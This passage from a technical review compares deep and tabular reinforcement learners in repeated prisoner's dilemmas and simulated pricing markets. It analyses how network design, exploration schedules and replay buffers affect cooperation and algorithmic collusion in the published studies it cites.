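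The result is consistent with networks learning less well than tables against a changing opponent, but it is weak evidence about DQNs. A recurrent network must learn what to remember as well as what to do, while a tabular learner receives the relevant history directly. The study also predates target networks by almost two decades.

Few recent experiments train two independent DQNs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Bertrand and colleagues trained a single shared network, which took about 6,000 iterations to learn win-stay, lose-shift. The tabular pair took nine rounds in the same game, though it had an easier task, with no exploration and ideal starting values. The difference still suggests that a network does not speed up learning in a game this small.

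Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, gave each player its own DQN in a population of 32 players with changing partners. The players kept exploring at ε = 0.05 and discarded their data after each update. When most players could meet most others, the population usually ended in mutual defection.

The design also makes cooperation harder to sustain. In these runs, each player saw only its opponent's last action, not its own. It could learn tit-for-tat, but it could not represent grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift, the two cooperative strategies that are equilibria over a range of discount factors. The defection may have come from the changing partners or from players not seeing their own last action, rather than from the networks, and there was no tabular version for comparison.

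### Whether networks collude faster in pricing games

Most of the evidence on larger games comes from simulated markets. Dorner (2021) argued in *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* that these simulations are often simple enough for simple algorithms to handle, and that these algorithms avoid many of the problems of practical machine learning. He expected that those problems could make collusion much harder to learn.

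Hettich's results, by contrast, suggest that neural networks can speed up convergence. In a market with two firms, his DQNs began to raise prices after about 20,000 periods and reached a profit gain of 63% by the end of 100,000. His tabular learners reached 67%, but they ran for a million periods. The DQNs also punished a forced price cut and then returned to higher prices together, much like win-stay, lose-shift players.

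Part of the tenfold difference in speed comes from the exploration schedule, which Hettich tied to the length of the run. In each run, ε fell to 0.015 at the halfway point and to 0.000225 at the end. It was about 0.19 when the DQNs began to raise prices, a level the tabular learners reached only after 200,000 periods because their schedule was ten times as long. While a rival's prices are mostly random, the best reply is to undercut them, so a longer schedule delays the rise in prices. Running the tabular learners on the shorter schedule would show how much of the difference it explains.

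One of Hettich's experiments comes close to this. He let a DQN compete with a tabular learner for 100,000 periods. The DQN charged low prices, drove its rival out of the market and earned more than the monopoly profit, while the tabular learner earned about the competitive profit. So the DQN learned faster on the same schedule, but it exploited its rival. With a million periods, the tabular learner caught up and the two colluded.

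Hettich's DQNs also maximised average profit per period, without discounting, whereas the tabular learners used γ = 0.95. He chose this objective because of a limit on what networks can represent. A table can store the best action for every state, but a network with too few weights may improve its actions in some states only by making them worse in others, and discounted values then do not always rank two strategies correctly. Against a fixed tit-for-tat seller, a DQN with discounting kept oscillating, while the version that maximised average profit learned smoothly and ended close to the best reply. But removing discounting also makes a learner as patient as possible, which makes collusion easier to sustain, so the comparison with the tabular learners changed the learner's patience along with its memory.

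Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reached a different conclusion. They compared five algorithms in three types of market, with 50 runs each. Tabular learners ran for 2,000,000 periods and the others for 200,000. One alternative to Q-learning was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and learns only from play under its current strategy.

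Deng and colleagues called an outcome dispersed if the two sellers' prices stayed far apart. Otherwise, they called it collusive if the average price was more than 5% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The table shows the share of runs with each outcome in the same type of market that both Calvano and colleagues and Hettich used.

| Algorithm | Competitive | Collusive | Dispersed |
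|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| DQN | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| PPO, any price | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| PPO, 15 prices | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Soft actor-critic | 12% | 80% | 8% |

In this market, DQNs were more likely than tabular Q-learners to settle on a common price, and also more likely to reach the competitive price. Their average price was close to the competitive level even with the collusive runs included.

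The other two markets are less informative. In one, the cheaper seller serves everyone and the competitive price is zero. For learners restricted to 15 prices between 0 and 1, the lowest price above zero was 0.071. If both sellers charge 0.071, neither can gain by undercutting, because the only lower price is zero, but Deng and colleagues' criterion counts 0.071 as collusive. In the market with limited capacity, they again take zero as the competitive price, but their demand formula does not support this. If one seller charges zero and sells its full capacity of 0.6 units, the other can charge 0.2, sell 0.2 units and earn 0.04 instead of nothing. The fact that no algorithm ended at a price of zero in this market is therefore poor evidence of collusion.

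The disagreement with Hettich over DQNs remains, but how each study chose its settings may explain much of it. Hettich searched over learning rates and buffer sizes and chose values at which the DQNs' profit gains were comparable to those of tabular learners, which favored settings that allow collusion. Deng and colleagues fixed one seller at the competitive price and chose the learning rate and discount factor with which the other seller reached that price fastest, which favored settings where sellers learn to compete quickly. They also kept discounting and used much larger networks, with two layers of 256 units instead of 32.

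Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024), in *By Fair Means or Foul*, found prices above the competitive level in all 90 of their runs, which used DQNs or PPO with three or five sellers. Each run lasted 3.65 million steps and there were no tabular learners for comparison, so the study does not show that networks converge quickly. Whether its runs converged at all depends on the definition used. Schlechtinger and colleagues averaged prices over episodes of 365 steps and counted a run as converged once this average varied little, even though the sellers kept raising and lowering their prices in a regular cycle within an episode. Calvano and colleagues used a stricter test, under which a repeating cycle can count as converged only if the strategies behind it have stopped changing, and a steady average cannot establish that they have.

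Their sellers also kept prices high when they could see only their own last price. A seller that cannot see a rival's price cut cannot punish it directly, so at least this result is easier to explain as a by-product of learning.

In Frick's study, results varied widely between runs of the same program. Over 100 runs of 50,000 periods, the profit gain ranged from 10% to 60%, with an average of about 30%. Sellers choosing prices uniformly at random would have had a profit gain of 40%. In 36% of his tests, a seller would have lost by undercutting its rival for one period. In the rest it could gain, though usually by no more than 1%. The share of unprofitable price cuts did not rise steadily during training. It was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, and 29% after 30,000.

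Frick also tried PPO, the algorithm that competed most in Deng and colleagues' study. It reached a profit gain above 80% in about 5,000 periods, faster than any of the DQNs, but it charged high prices whatever the rival did. A network can reach high prices quickly without learning a strategy that would protect them from undercutting.

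## How much the exploration rate and schedule decide

Hettich's networks owed part of their lead over tabular learners to a shorter exploration schedule. The schedule matters for tabular learners too, because a random move affects both players. It gives the learner data about an action it would otherwise avoid, but it also makes the learner a less reliable partner and can disrupt an established pattern of play. Raising ε can therefore increase or reduce cooperation, depending on which effect is strongest.

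### What random moves do in the four-state game

Suppose two players always defect except when they move at random, with ε = 0.1. To learn the reward for continued cooperation, they must both cooperate twice in a row, first to reach CC and then again from there. Each of these four choices has a probability of 0.05, so the chance that a given pair of rounds contains all four is one in 160,000. At ε = 0.01, the chance is one in 1.6 billion, which is 10,000 times lower. Players can also stop defecting in other ways, such as the one in Bertrand and colleagues' proof, but that one requires optimistic starting values.

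Random moves also weaken the reason to cooperate. At ε = 1, the other player always moves at random, so its next move does not depend on yours and defecting is best in every state. Frick makes the same point about pricing, where a seller cannot learn to collude while its rival prices at random, because the rival will not punish a price cut.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculated how low the exploration rate ε must be for cooperation to be an equilibrium. They reduced the market of Calvano and colleagues to two prices, competitive and monopoly, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma with T = 0.368, R = 0.338, P = 0.223 and S = 0.118. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, grim trigger is a best reply to itself only if ε is below 0.515, and win-stay, lose-shift only if ε is below 0.292. Against a win-stay, lose-shift player who never explores, cooperating after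 mutual cooperation is worth 0.078 more than defecting. This advantage falls to 0.048 at ε = 0.1 and disappears at ε = 0.292.

Random moves also interrupt cooperation that the players have already learned. At ε = 0.1 they interrupt it in 9.75% of rounds, so a run of mutual cooperation lasts about 10 rounds on average, and only 13% of runs survive for 20 rounds. At ε = 0.01 the average run lasts 100 rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift players recover quickly enough that both cooperate in 82% of rounds at ε = 0.1. Grim-trigger players both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds, because after an interruption it takes 400 rounds on average before both happen to cooperate again.

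### Constant exploration, a floor and a fall to zero

If the exploration rate is ε = e^(−βt) with β = 0.0001, each player makes about 10,000 random draws in total, however long the run lasts. After about 92,000 rounds, a player can expect only one more random draw. After 138,000 rounds, the chance of another is about 1%.

The table compares this schedule with a constant ε of 0.1 and with a schedule that follows the same curve but stops falling at 0.01. It covers one million rounds.

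| Schedule | Random draws per player in the first 100,000 rounds | Random draws per player in the next 900,000 | Later rounds in which both players take the non-greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 2,250 |
| Falling to 0.01 | 10,400 | 9,000 | 22 |
| Falling to zero | 10,000 | fewer than 1 | 0 |

All three schedules produce about the same amount of exploration in the first 100,000 rounds. The two falling schedules concentrate it at the start, when the other player is also moving mostly at random and defection is the best reply.

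Later in training, players with a constant ε of 0.1 can keep switching between strategies, while those whose ε falls to zero keep whatever pattern they have reached. With a floor of 0.01, strategies can still change, but may do so very rarely. Heavy early exploration may then influence behaviour long after it has ended, as the starting Q-values did in Meylahn and Schäfer's runs with low ε and α.

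### Learning before exploration runs out

Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of their two-price game with β = 0.0001 and α = 0.15. On this schedule, ε drops below the limit for grim trigger at round 6,633 and below the limit for win-stay, lose-shift at about round 12,300. Pairs of players using each strategy began to accumulate only after ε fell below that strategy's limit. By the end, 41% of runs had reached win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% grim trigger and 3.6% always defect. The remaining 53% settled on pairs of strategies that were not equilibria.

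They then varied β. The third column of the table gives the expected number of later rounds in which both players would cooperate by chance if they still always defect when win-stay, lose-shift first becomes an equilibrium. It is calculated as ε²/(8β), with ε = 0.292.

| β | Win-stay, lose-shift possible from round | Later rounds of joint cooperation by chance | Runs ending in grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift |
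|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 10,700 | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 1,070 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 107 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 11 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | 1 | 1% |

If exploration fades too quickly, the players hardly ever both cooperate (CC) once cooperation has become worth learning. They also need to reach CC several times close together, because independent learners have to switch to cooperation at about the same time. Slower schedules help only up to a point. Reducing β from 0.00001 to 0.000001 gives the players ten times as many opportunities but hardly changes the result, so something other than too little exploration must keep the remaining runs from reaching cooperation.

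Starting at ε = 0.292, where win-stay, lose-shift is possible almost at once, did not help either, as learning was still slow and only about 36% of runs reached that strategy. With ε held constant at 0.1, den Boer and colleagues found that collusion could be substantially lower. This is consistent with Meylahn and Schäfer's stability boundary, which predicts mostly defection for these payoffs at any γ. The same game can therefore produce mostly defection under constant exploration and lasting cooperation in a large share of runs when exploration fades.

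Some of that lasting cooperation is fragile. At the end, both players charged the high price about 75% of the time, although fewer than half of the runs had reached a cooperative equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues give an example of a pair of strategies that could become fixed when exploration stops. Alice and Bob both cooperate unless Alice alone defected in the previous round. If Alice defects once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, which looks like punishment because Alice loses by it if γ is above 0.27. But if Bob defects once, both cooperate in the next round, so he gains. Bob could discover this if he kept exploring, but he never will after exploration has stopped.

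Den Boer and colleagues also question whether firms would benefit from such slow learning. With γ = 0.95, profits after the first 165 rounds add less than 0.1% to a firm's total discounted profit. In the market with 15 prices, the learners set prices at random in an average of more than 164 of those rounds. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* (2026) concludes that the timescales on which Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria are irrelevant to the firm's objective.

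A firm that changes its prices every minute would discount the next round much less, so its γ would be closer to 1. At γ = 0.999975, the relevant horizon is just over 400,000 rounds. But in the two-price simulations, the share of cooperative equilibria fell to zero as γ approached 1, even when exploration faded ten times more slowly. Den Boer and colleagues suggest that the correct Q-values become so large that the estimates cannot reach them before exploration fades out.

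### Softmax exploration

An ε-greedy learner makes costly mistakes as often as cheap ones. Softmax exploration, also known as logit or Boltzmann exploration, makes costly mistakes rarer. With two actions, the probability of choosing the one with the lower Q-value is

1/(1 + e^(gap/τ)),

where the gap is the difference between the two Q-values and τ, the temperature, sets the amount of randomness. At τ = 0.2, a gap of 1 gives an error rate of 0.7% and a gap of 0.2 gives 27%. The temperature has to suit the size of the payoffs, because multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

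*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) connects ε-greedy and softmax exploration to different kinds of equilibrium. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium must be robust to small random errors, and ε-greedy learning implicitly targets one. A proper equilibrium also assumes that players make an error less often the more it lowers their payoff, as softmax learners do.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, softmax can favour either cooperation or defection, depending on which has the larger gap between the values of the two actions. In the game of Bertrand and colleagues, with payoffs of 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8 and γ = 0.6, the gap is 0.76 for win-stay, lose-shift players after mutual cooperation and 0.2 for players who always defect. At a temperature of 0.2, cooperators make an error in 2% of choices and defectors in 27%. With payoffs of 50, 40, 25 and 12, γ = 0.9 and a temperature of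 5, the gaps are 3.5 and 13, and cooperators err 33% of the time and defectors 7%. These error rates are calculated from the gaps without exploration, and the errors themselves would change the gaps. The effect of the gap on error rates may be why memoryless cooperation could survive in Dolgopolov's analysis only with softmax exploration.

### A population of 900 agents with one network

The most detailed study of exploration in DQNs, *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026), found that softmax exploration undermined cooperation. Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid with edges that wrap around. In each round, every agent chose one action to play against all four of its neighbours and received the average payoff. The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + d and S = −d, with d between 0.1 and 0.4. All the agents shared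 one DQN with 96 hidden units and one replay buffer. The network's input was the last actions of the agent and its four neighbours.

Weng and Lee lowered the temperature linearly over 95,000 rounds of training, and they describe each schedule by its average temperature over the first half of training. After training, they switched learning off and measured how often the agents cooperated over 5,000 rounds at a temperature of 0.1. Each result is an average over 30 runs.

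The more the agents had explored, the less they cooperated, and a larger d made this worse. At d = 0.25, cooperation was relatively high at average temperatures up to 0.2 and markedly lower above that. The pattern was similar with 1,600 and 2,500 agents. Changing the size of the network, the replay buffer, the discount factor or the optimiser affected the level of cooperation but did not stop the decline.

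Training remained stable and the Q-values stayed bounded, but the average gap between the value of cooperating and the value of defecting shrank towards zero as exploration increased. The network reliably settled on these nearly equal values, and the agents rarely cooperated. Weng and Lee attribute this to the shared network, which has to fit the experience of agents that face many different situations and are all disturbed by each other's random moves.

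To test this explanation, Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. For the single network, the largest d at which agents still cooperated more than 55% of the time fell steadily as exploration increased. The groups cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee had to use a cooperation level of 15% for them. The largest d at which the groups exceeded that level fell at first but partly recovered at high exploration, so splitting the network made cooperation less sensitive to exploration as well as rarer.

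Adding information to the network's input worked better. Four cooperating neighbours may indicate stable cooperation at one stage of training and be a coincidence at another, and the network could not distinguish these cases from its original input. Adding the current temperature helped a little at low and moderate exploration but made things worse at high exploration. Adding a signal for training progress helped considerably, but only within a narrow range. With both signals, cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased.

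Weng and Lee's measure of cooperation leaves some doubt about what the agents had learned. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent whose two action values differ by 0.02 picks the lower-valued action 45% of the time, so much of its behaviour is random when the values are this close. Weng and Lee report the same decline when agents act greedily, but they give a temperature of 1 for that test, which would make choices more random.

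The results also provide little evidence about two independent learners, which do not share a neural network and can change their strategies separately. An agent on the grid cannot punish one neighbour without punishing the other three. Random moves also interrupt cooperation more often in a group. With ε-greedy exploration at 0.1, at least one of an agent and its four neighbours would depart from its greedy action in 23% of rounds, compared with about 10% for two players. Cooperation also depended on the pattern of connections, and was low even with little exploration in a small-world network, where some links connect distant agents.

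### When owners choose the exploration rate

Researchers usually give both players the same exploration rate, but competing firms would each choose their own. Conjeaud proves that when the owners of memoryless learners each choose a rate, both earn more than they would from permanent mutual defection. The proof depends on what happens if one program never explores.

Suppose the payoffs are 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8, and Alice sets her program's exploration rate ε to zero while Bob sets his to 0.1. Both programs eventually assign defection the higher Q-value. Alice's then defects in every round, while Bob's still cooperates by chance in 5% of them. Alice earns 2.09 per round on average and Bob earns 1.99, compared with 2 from mutual defection. An owner who earns 2 or less against a program that explores can therefore do better by switching exploration off. If both owners switch it off, they also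 average more than 2, because some starting Q-values lead to permanent cooperation.

It is thus one equilibrium for neither program to explore. In simulations of a pricing game with 15 prices, Conjeaud found a second equilibrium, in which both programs explore more than would maximise their joint profit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the program that explores more can exploit its partner for a while. The partner's owner can limit this by raising its own program's exploration rate, but that shortens the periods of mutual cooperation. If the rates go too high, these periods disappear, so both owners have a reason to limit their rates.

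With more players, each owner's choice has less effect on overall cooperation, so each owner is more tempted to explore more. Conjeaud found that average payoffs fell as the number of players rose, and fell much further when owners chose their exploration rates than when every program kept the two-player equilibrium rate.

### When more exploration helps

Exploration promotes cooperation when it gets players out of defection more easily than out of cooperation. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a defector that cooperates by chance usually earns S, which doesn't encourage it to cooperate again. This can change if cooperation also improves the players' environment. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' actions affect whether their environment is prosperous.

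Their learners are actor-critic programs, which learn action values and adjust the probabilities of actions separately. For two actions, let z be the logarithm of the odds of cooperating and D the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting. Geng and colleagues show that on average z changes at a rate proportional to

D − ηz,

where η is the strength of exploration. If η is zero and defecting has the higher value, z keeps falling until the learner almost never cooperates. If η is positive, z comes to rest at D/η, which gives the same probabilities as softmax at temperature η. The learners then keep cooperating some of the time, which helps to preserve the prosperous environment and so raises the value of cooperating. With patient learners and intermediate exploration, the defecting outcome could disappear entirely, leaving cooperation as the only place to settle. If η is too large,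 the actions become nearly random.

It also matters which players explore, because a defector that departs from its usual action cooperates, while a cooperator that does so defects. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, used this asymmetry in a population of 40,000 tabular learners on a grid. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation and defecting lowered it, and reputation could count towards the agent's reward. Each agent's exploration rate depended on how its reputation compared with its neighbours' average. With a baseline ε of 0.1 and the strongest adjustment, for example, an agent half the reputation scale below that average explores at a rate of 0.29, and one equally far above it explores at 0.03.

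Cooperation rose when low-reputation agents explored more and fell when high-reputation agents did. Cooperation was most vulnerable at intermediate baseline exploration rates, whereas in Weng and Lee's population more exploration always meant less cooperation. In a system like this one, lowering a high exploration rate to protect cooperation could at first reduce it.

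## How much the replay buffer decides

The replay buffer determines how long the results of a DQN's exploration keep affecting its Q-values. Training on a mix of recent and older rounds makes learning more stable for a single learner, because the game does not change and the old data stay accurate. With two learners, the older rounds may come from before the opponent changed its strategy.

Son and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding their data after each update, but doing so also removes the steadying effect of older rounds.

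### A buffer that mixes two opponents

Suppose a learner has a buffer of 10,000 rounds, the payoffs are 50, 40, 25 and 12, and γ = 0.8. Apart from rare random moves, both players have defected every round for a long time. The opponent then switches to win-stay, lose-shift, and the learner's best reply is now the same strategy.

By 2,500 rounds after the switch, three quarters of the buffer is out of date. The old data are misleading only about DD, because both opponents defect after CD and DC, and CC hardly ever occurred before the switch. Almost every old round began in DD, but only every second new round has, because the new opponent alternates between cooperating and defecting while the learner keeps defecting. The buffer therefore holds about 7,500 old rounds that began in DD and 1,250 new ones, so about 86% of its data on DD are out of date.

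A network trained on these rounds learns the values for an opponent that cooperates after DD one time in seven, although neither the old nor the new opponent behaves that way. The table shows the values after DD, assuming the network fits its data exactly and the learner keeps defecting.

| Rounds since the switch | Old share of the buffer | Old share of rounds that began in DD | Value of cooperating after DD | Value of defecting after DD |
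|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 112 | 125 |
| 2,500 | 75% | 86% | 133 | 141 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 67% | 155 | 158 |
| 6,300 | 37% | 54% | 167 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 200 | 198 |

The values in the last row are correct from the moment the opponent switches, but the learner keeps defecting for about 6,300 rounds. This delay is proportional to buffer size, so it would be about 630 rounds with a buffer of 1,000 and 63,000 with a buffer of 100,000. With the original buffer and γ = 0.9, the delay would be only about 2,400 rounds, because a more patient learner gives more weight to the cooperation that could follow.

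The opponent may not wait that long. While the learner defects, the opponent earns 12 and 25 in alternate rounds, less than the 25 it would get every round by defecting. Its buffer is full of rounds against a player that always defects, and the learner still plays that way, so the opponent will probably go back to defecting before the learner responds. Replay therefore makes it harder for two learners to leave mutual defection together.

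### What the buffer holds during cooperation

Now suppose both players follow win-stay, lose-shift with ε = 0.01, so each takes the non-greedy action in 0.5% of rounds. A buffer of 10,000 rounds then holds about 9,800 that began in CC, 100 in DD, 50 in CD and 50 in DC.

The learner defects in nearly all of the 50 CD rounds. The buffer holds an average of 0.25 rounds in which the learner cooperated after CD, so most of the time it holds none. A training sample of 32 rounds has an 85% chance of containing no CD rounds. Yet these few CD rounds keep the learner's response to a defection from changing as the network's shared weights drift. If exploration stops, the last CD rounds leave the buffer within 10,000 rounds. Even with exploration, a buffer of 500 would hold only two or three CD rounds on average, and about 8% of the time it would hold none.

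A large buffer thus helps to preserve cooperation, and it does little to delay a learner that needs to stop cooperating. If the opponent goes back to always defecting, the players alternate between CD and DD, and after about 200 rounds the buffer holds as many new rounds that began in DD as old rounds that did. In the opposite case, the buffer held thousands of old rounds alongside the new ones.

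### Weighting or labelling old data

In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) argued that a learner without a replay buffer can follow gradual changes in the other agents' behaviour, but one with a buffer keeps training on obsolete experience. Earlier researchers had used short buffers or removed replay altogether, which wastes data and can make training unstable. The paper proposed two remedies.

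Their first remedy gives obsolete data less weight. The program stores each round with the probability that the other agents would act as they did. When it later trains on that round, it multiplies the loss by the current probability of those actions divided by the stored probability. In the example, with ε = 0.01, an old round in which the opponent defected after DD gets a weight of 0.005/0.995, or about 0.005.

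An old round in which the opponent cooperated by accident would get a weight of 199, and a few such rounds could dominate training. Foerster and colleagues therefore kept all weights between 0.01 and 2. With these limits, the data after 2,500 rounds would show the opponent cooperating after DD 94% of the time instead of one time in seven, and the learner would already have switched. But this method requires the other agents' action probabilities, which a designer training a whole team has but a firm would not normally know for a rival's pricing program.

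The second remedy keeps the old data at full weight but labels them. Foerster and colleagues added the exploration rate and the training step number to the network's input, a label they called a fingerprint. The network in the example could then learn that the opponent defected after DD early in training but cooperated after it later. The signals that Weng and Lee added to their network's input work in much the same way.

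Foerster and colleagues tested both remedies in battles from the video game StarCraft. Teams of three or five soldiers, each with its own learner, fought an equal number controlled by the game. Learners without replay did worst. Once exploration was rare, they had adapted too closely to their usual play, and a random move could take them to situations where their estimates were long out of date. Ordinary replay did better in every test, even with obsolete data in the buffer.

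For networks without memory, fingerprints improved the results greatly and weights only slightly, and using both was no better than using fingerprints alone. Recurrent networks benefited less because they could partly infer the stage of training from how the soldiers had moved so far, since movements were more random early in training. All the soldiers on a team shared the same reward, so the experiment does not show how replay affects learners that can gain by defecting.

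### Larger buffers and less defection

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied independent DQNs in games where an agent could gain by defecting. Cooperation and defection in these games are patterns of behaviour that the agents must learn, rather than single actions.

In Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a while. Each can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is out of the game for a set time. Hitting the other player earns nothing directly, but it leaves all the apples to the shooter. Leibo and colleagues measured defection by how often players fired. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward that grows with the number of wolves nearby. Hunting alone counts as defection.

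"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" trained some players of Gathering and Wolfpack in conditions that favoured cooperation and others in conditions that favoured defection. It then matched the players in different combinations and used their average rewards as the familiar payoffs T, R, P and S. When Gathering was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Wolfpack could be a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken, depending on its settings.

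The standard network had two hidden layers of 32 units, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. The exploration rate ε fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.1. Players in Gathering fired more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the other player for longer. Wolves hunted together more when the group reward was larger or the capture distance was greater.

Leibo and colleagues then compared the standard buffer of 100,000 steps with one of 1,000,000. Players defected less with the larger buffer in both games. They suggest that it gave the players more experience of each other's behaviour. In Gathering, this helped players avoid the beam more than it helped them aim it, and in Wolfpack it gave the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

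More patient players, those with a higher γ, defected more in both games. Patience supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in Gathering the benefit of defecting comes later, because a player first spends time shooting and then collects the extra apples. When apples were very plentiful, even patient players did not learn to shoot, because one player could not collect them all.

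Larger networks increased defection in Gathering but reduced it in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks helping with the harder task in each game. In Gathering, aiming at a moving player is harder than collecting apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

The buffer result may likewise reflect skill more than strategy. When a player dodges well, its opponent gains less by shooting, so firing would fall even if neither player had learned to reward cooperation or punish defection. The four-state prisoner's dilemma has no such skills to learn.

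Even the larger buffer was short compared with the length of training. The main Gathering experiment lasted 40 million steps, and in a run of that length the two buffers would hold the latest 0.25% and 2.5% of play. Foerster and colleagues cite this study as an example of using short, recent buffers. A buffer of a million steps may contain little obsolete data if the other player changes slowly enough.

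### Replay and competitive prices

Replay had a very different effect in the pricing market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Han (2021), in *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay*, first changed only the update rule of the tabular learners, so that each period they updated their estimates from a randomly chosen past period instead of the latest one. Low prices became more common, although many prices stayed above the competitive level.

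Han then trained two DQNs for a million periods, with a buffer of 2,000 periods and random samples of 128. By the end of the reported run, they mostly charged between 1.43 and 1.55. They had learned to charge the same price whatever had happened in the previous period. When Han forced one seller to change its price for a single period, both went straight back to their usual prices.

When the DQNs always trained on exactly the latest 128 periods, prices rose slightly, to just above 1.51, and each seller settled on one or two prices. Han argues that random sampling breaks up the sequences of similar prices that sellers use to coordinate. Dorner suggests instead that replay makes non-stationarity worse.

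Buffers of 2,000 and 200,000 periods gave about the same result. Training on all of the latest 128 periods is the same as having a buffer of 128, so it differed from these two in size as well as in the way of sampling. Size may matter up to a few thousand periods and make little difference after that.

The choice of which periods to store affected prices far more than the number stored. In another version, each seller stored only the periods in which it had earned no more than its rival. Prices then rose to 1.79 within about 375,000 periods, and again the sellers did not punish price cuts. When costs are equal, this rule excludes every period in which a seller profited by undercutting its rival, so its network never trains on the outcomes that most favor lowering the price.

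Han's experiments do not show that replay generally prevents collusion. Han found that the networks often changed only the part of their estimates that was the same in every state, and a seller that always charges the same price cannot punish a price cut. The cause might therefore be the network or its training settings as well as replay. With a learning rate of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, prices ended at 1.67, although the result then depended on the starting values. Hettich's DQNs also used replay in the same market, but they learned to collude and to punish price cuts.

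### Buffers that are too large or too small

In *Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria*, Graf, Zobernig and colleagues (2021) tested five buffer sizes in a bidding game. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which is related to DQN but has a second network that chooses the bid, so bids can be any number in a range. Two firms offered the same product, and either could meet the whole demand. The only equilibrium was for both to bid their production cost of 20.

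| Buffer size in rounds | Result |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | Bids took more than 100,000 rounds to reach cost |
| 5,000 | About 50,000 rounds |
| 500 | About 20,000 rounds, then stable |
| 256 and 129 | Bids approached cost quickly but did not always stay there |

The times are for the fastest of ten runs at each buffer size. Graf and colleagues explain that a large buffer keeps early rounds in which high bids succeeded, so the firms undercut each other only slightly and bids fall slowly. With a very small buffer, the data no longer show that departing from the equilibrium is costly, and the firms start trying other bids again.

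The largest buffer worked well in a second game, where neither firm could meet the whole demand alone. With suitable settings, nearly every run reached an equilibrium within 15,000 rounds. Those runs were too short to fill a buffer of 50,000, so the firms could still train on every round they had played. Old data therefore do not always prevent learners from reaching an equilibrium.

### Speed, steadiness and the level of cooperation

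These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Graf and colleagues measured how quickly firms learned to compete. If they had stopped after 30,000 rounds, a buffer of 50,000 would have appeared to support higher prices than one of 500, even though firms with either buffer were heading for the same equilibrium. In the example at the start of this section, a large buffer delayed cooperation instead. A slow learner keeps its old behaviour for longer, whether that is cooperation or defection.

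In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) trained StarCraft teams with QMIX, a method that combines the agents' Q-values into one value for the team. Training was steadier with a buffer of 5,000 battles than with one of 20,000. They attribute this partly to data becoming obsolete faster when several agents learn at once.

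A newer study, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found no such harm from larger buffers. The researchers trained programs by self-play in three games with hidden information, including liar's dice, using buffers from one to 64 times the size of the latest batch of play. The larger buffers did not make the programs easier to exploit. But the researchers used replay to train only the network that estimates values. The players also had no opportunity to cooperate, because one player's gain in these games is the other's loss.

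Recent work on single learners suggests that the number of rounds in a buffer does not fully measure its age. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trained a pair of Q-functions on Atari games and found that they performed better with one update every eight steps than with one every four, although the slower rate did not help ordinary Double DQN. With fewer updates, the buffer contains data from fewer and more recent versions of the policy. A buffer of 10,000 rounds spans 1,250 updates at one update every eight rounds, compared with 10,000 at one update per round.

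A buffer may also be able to keep varied data without keeping everything. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) combined 10,000 recent steps with 90,000 selected older ones. In Atari games, this method performed better than a buffer of the latest 100,000 steps, although it also changed how the targets were computed. For two learners, a similar selection could preserve the rare CD and DC rounds, but it would also preserve data about strategies the opponent no longer uses.

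Only some of the studies measured the level of cooperation, and their results conflict. A tenfold larger buffer reduced defection in Leibo and colleagues' study, while a hundredfold larger one made no clear difference to prices in Han's. Leibo and colleagues' players had skills that more data could improve, and Han's sellers ignored their rival's last price, so neither result shows how replay affects a strategy of reward and punishment. In Weng and Lee's population, larger buffers were also associated with more cooperation when exploration was low, but 900 agents shared one buffer, and its standard 90,000 entries covered only the last 100 rounds.

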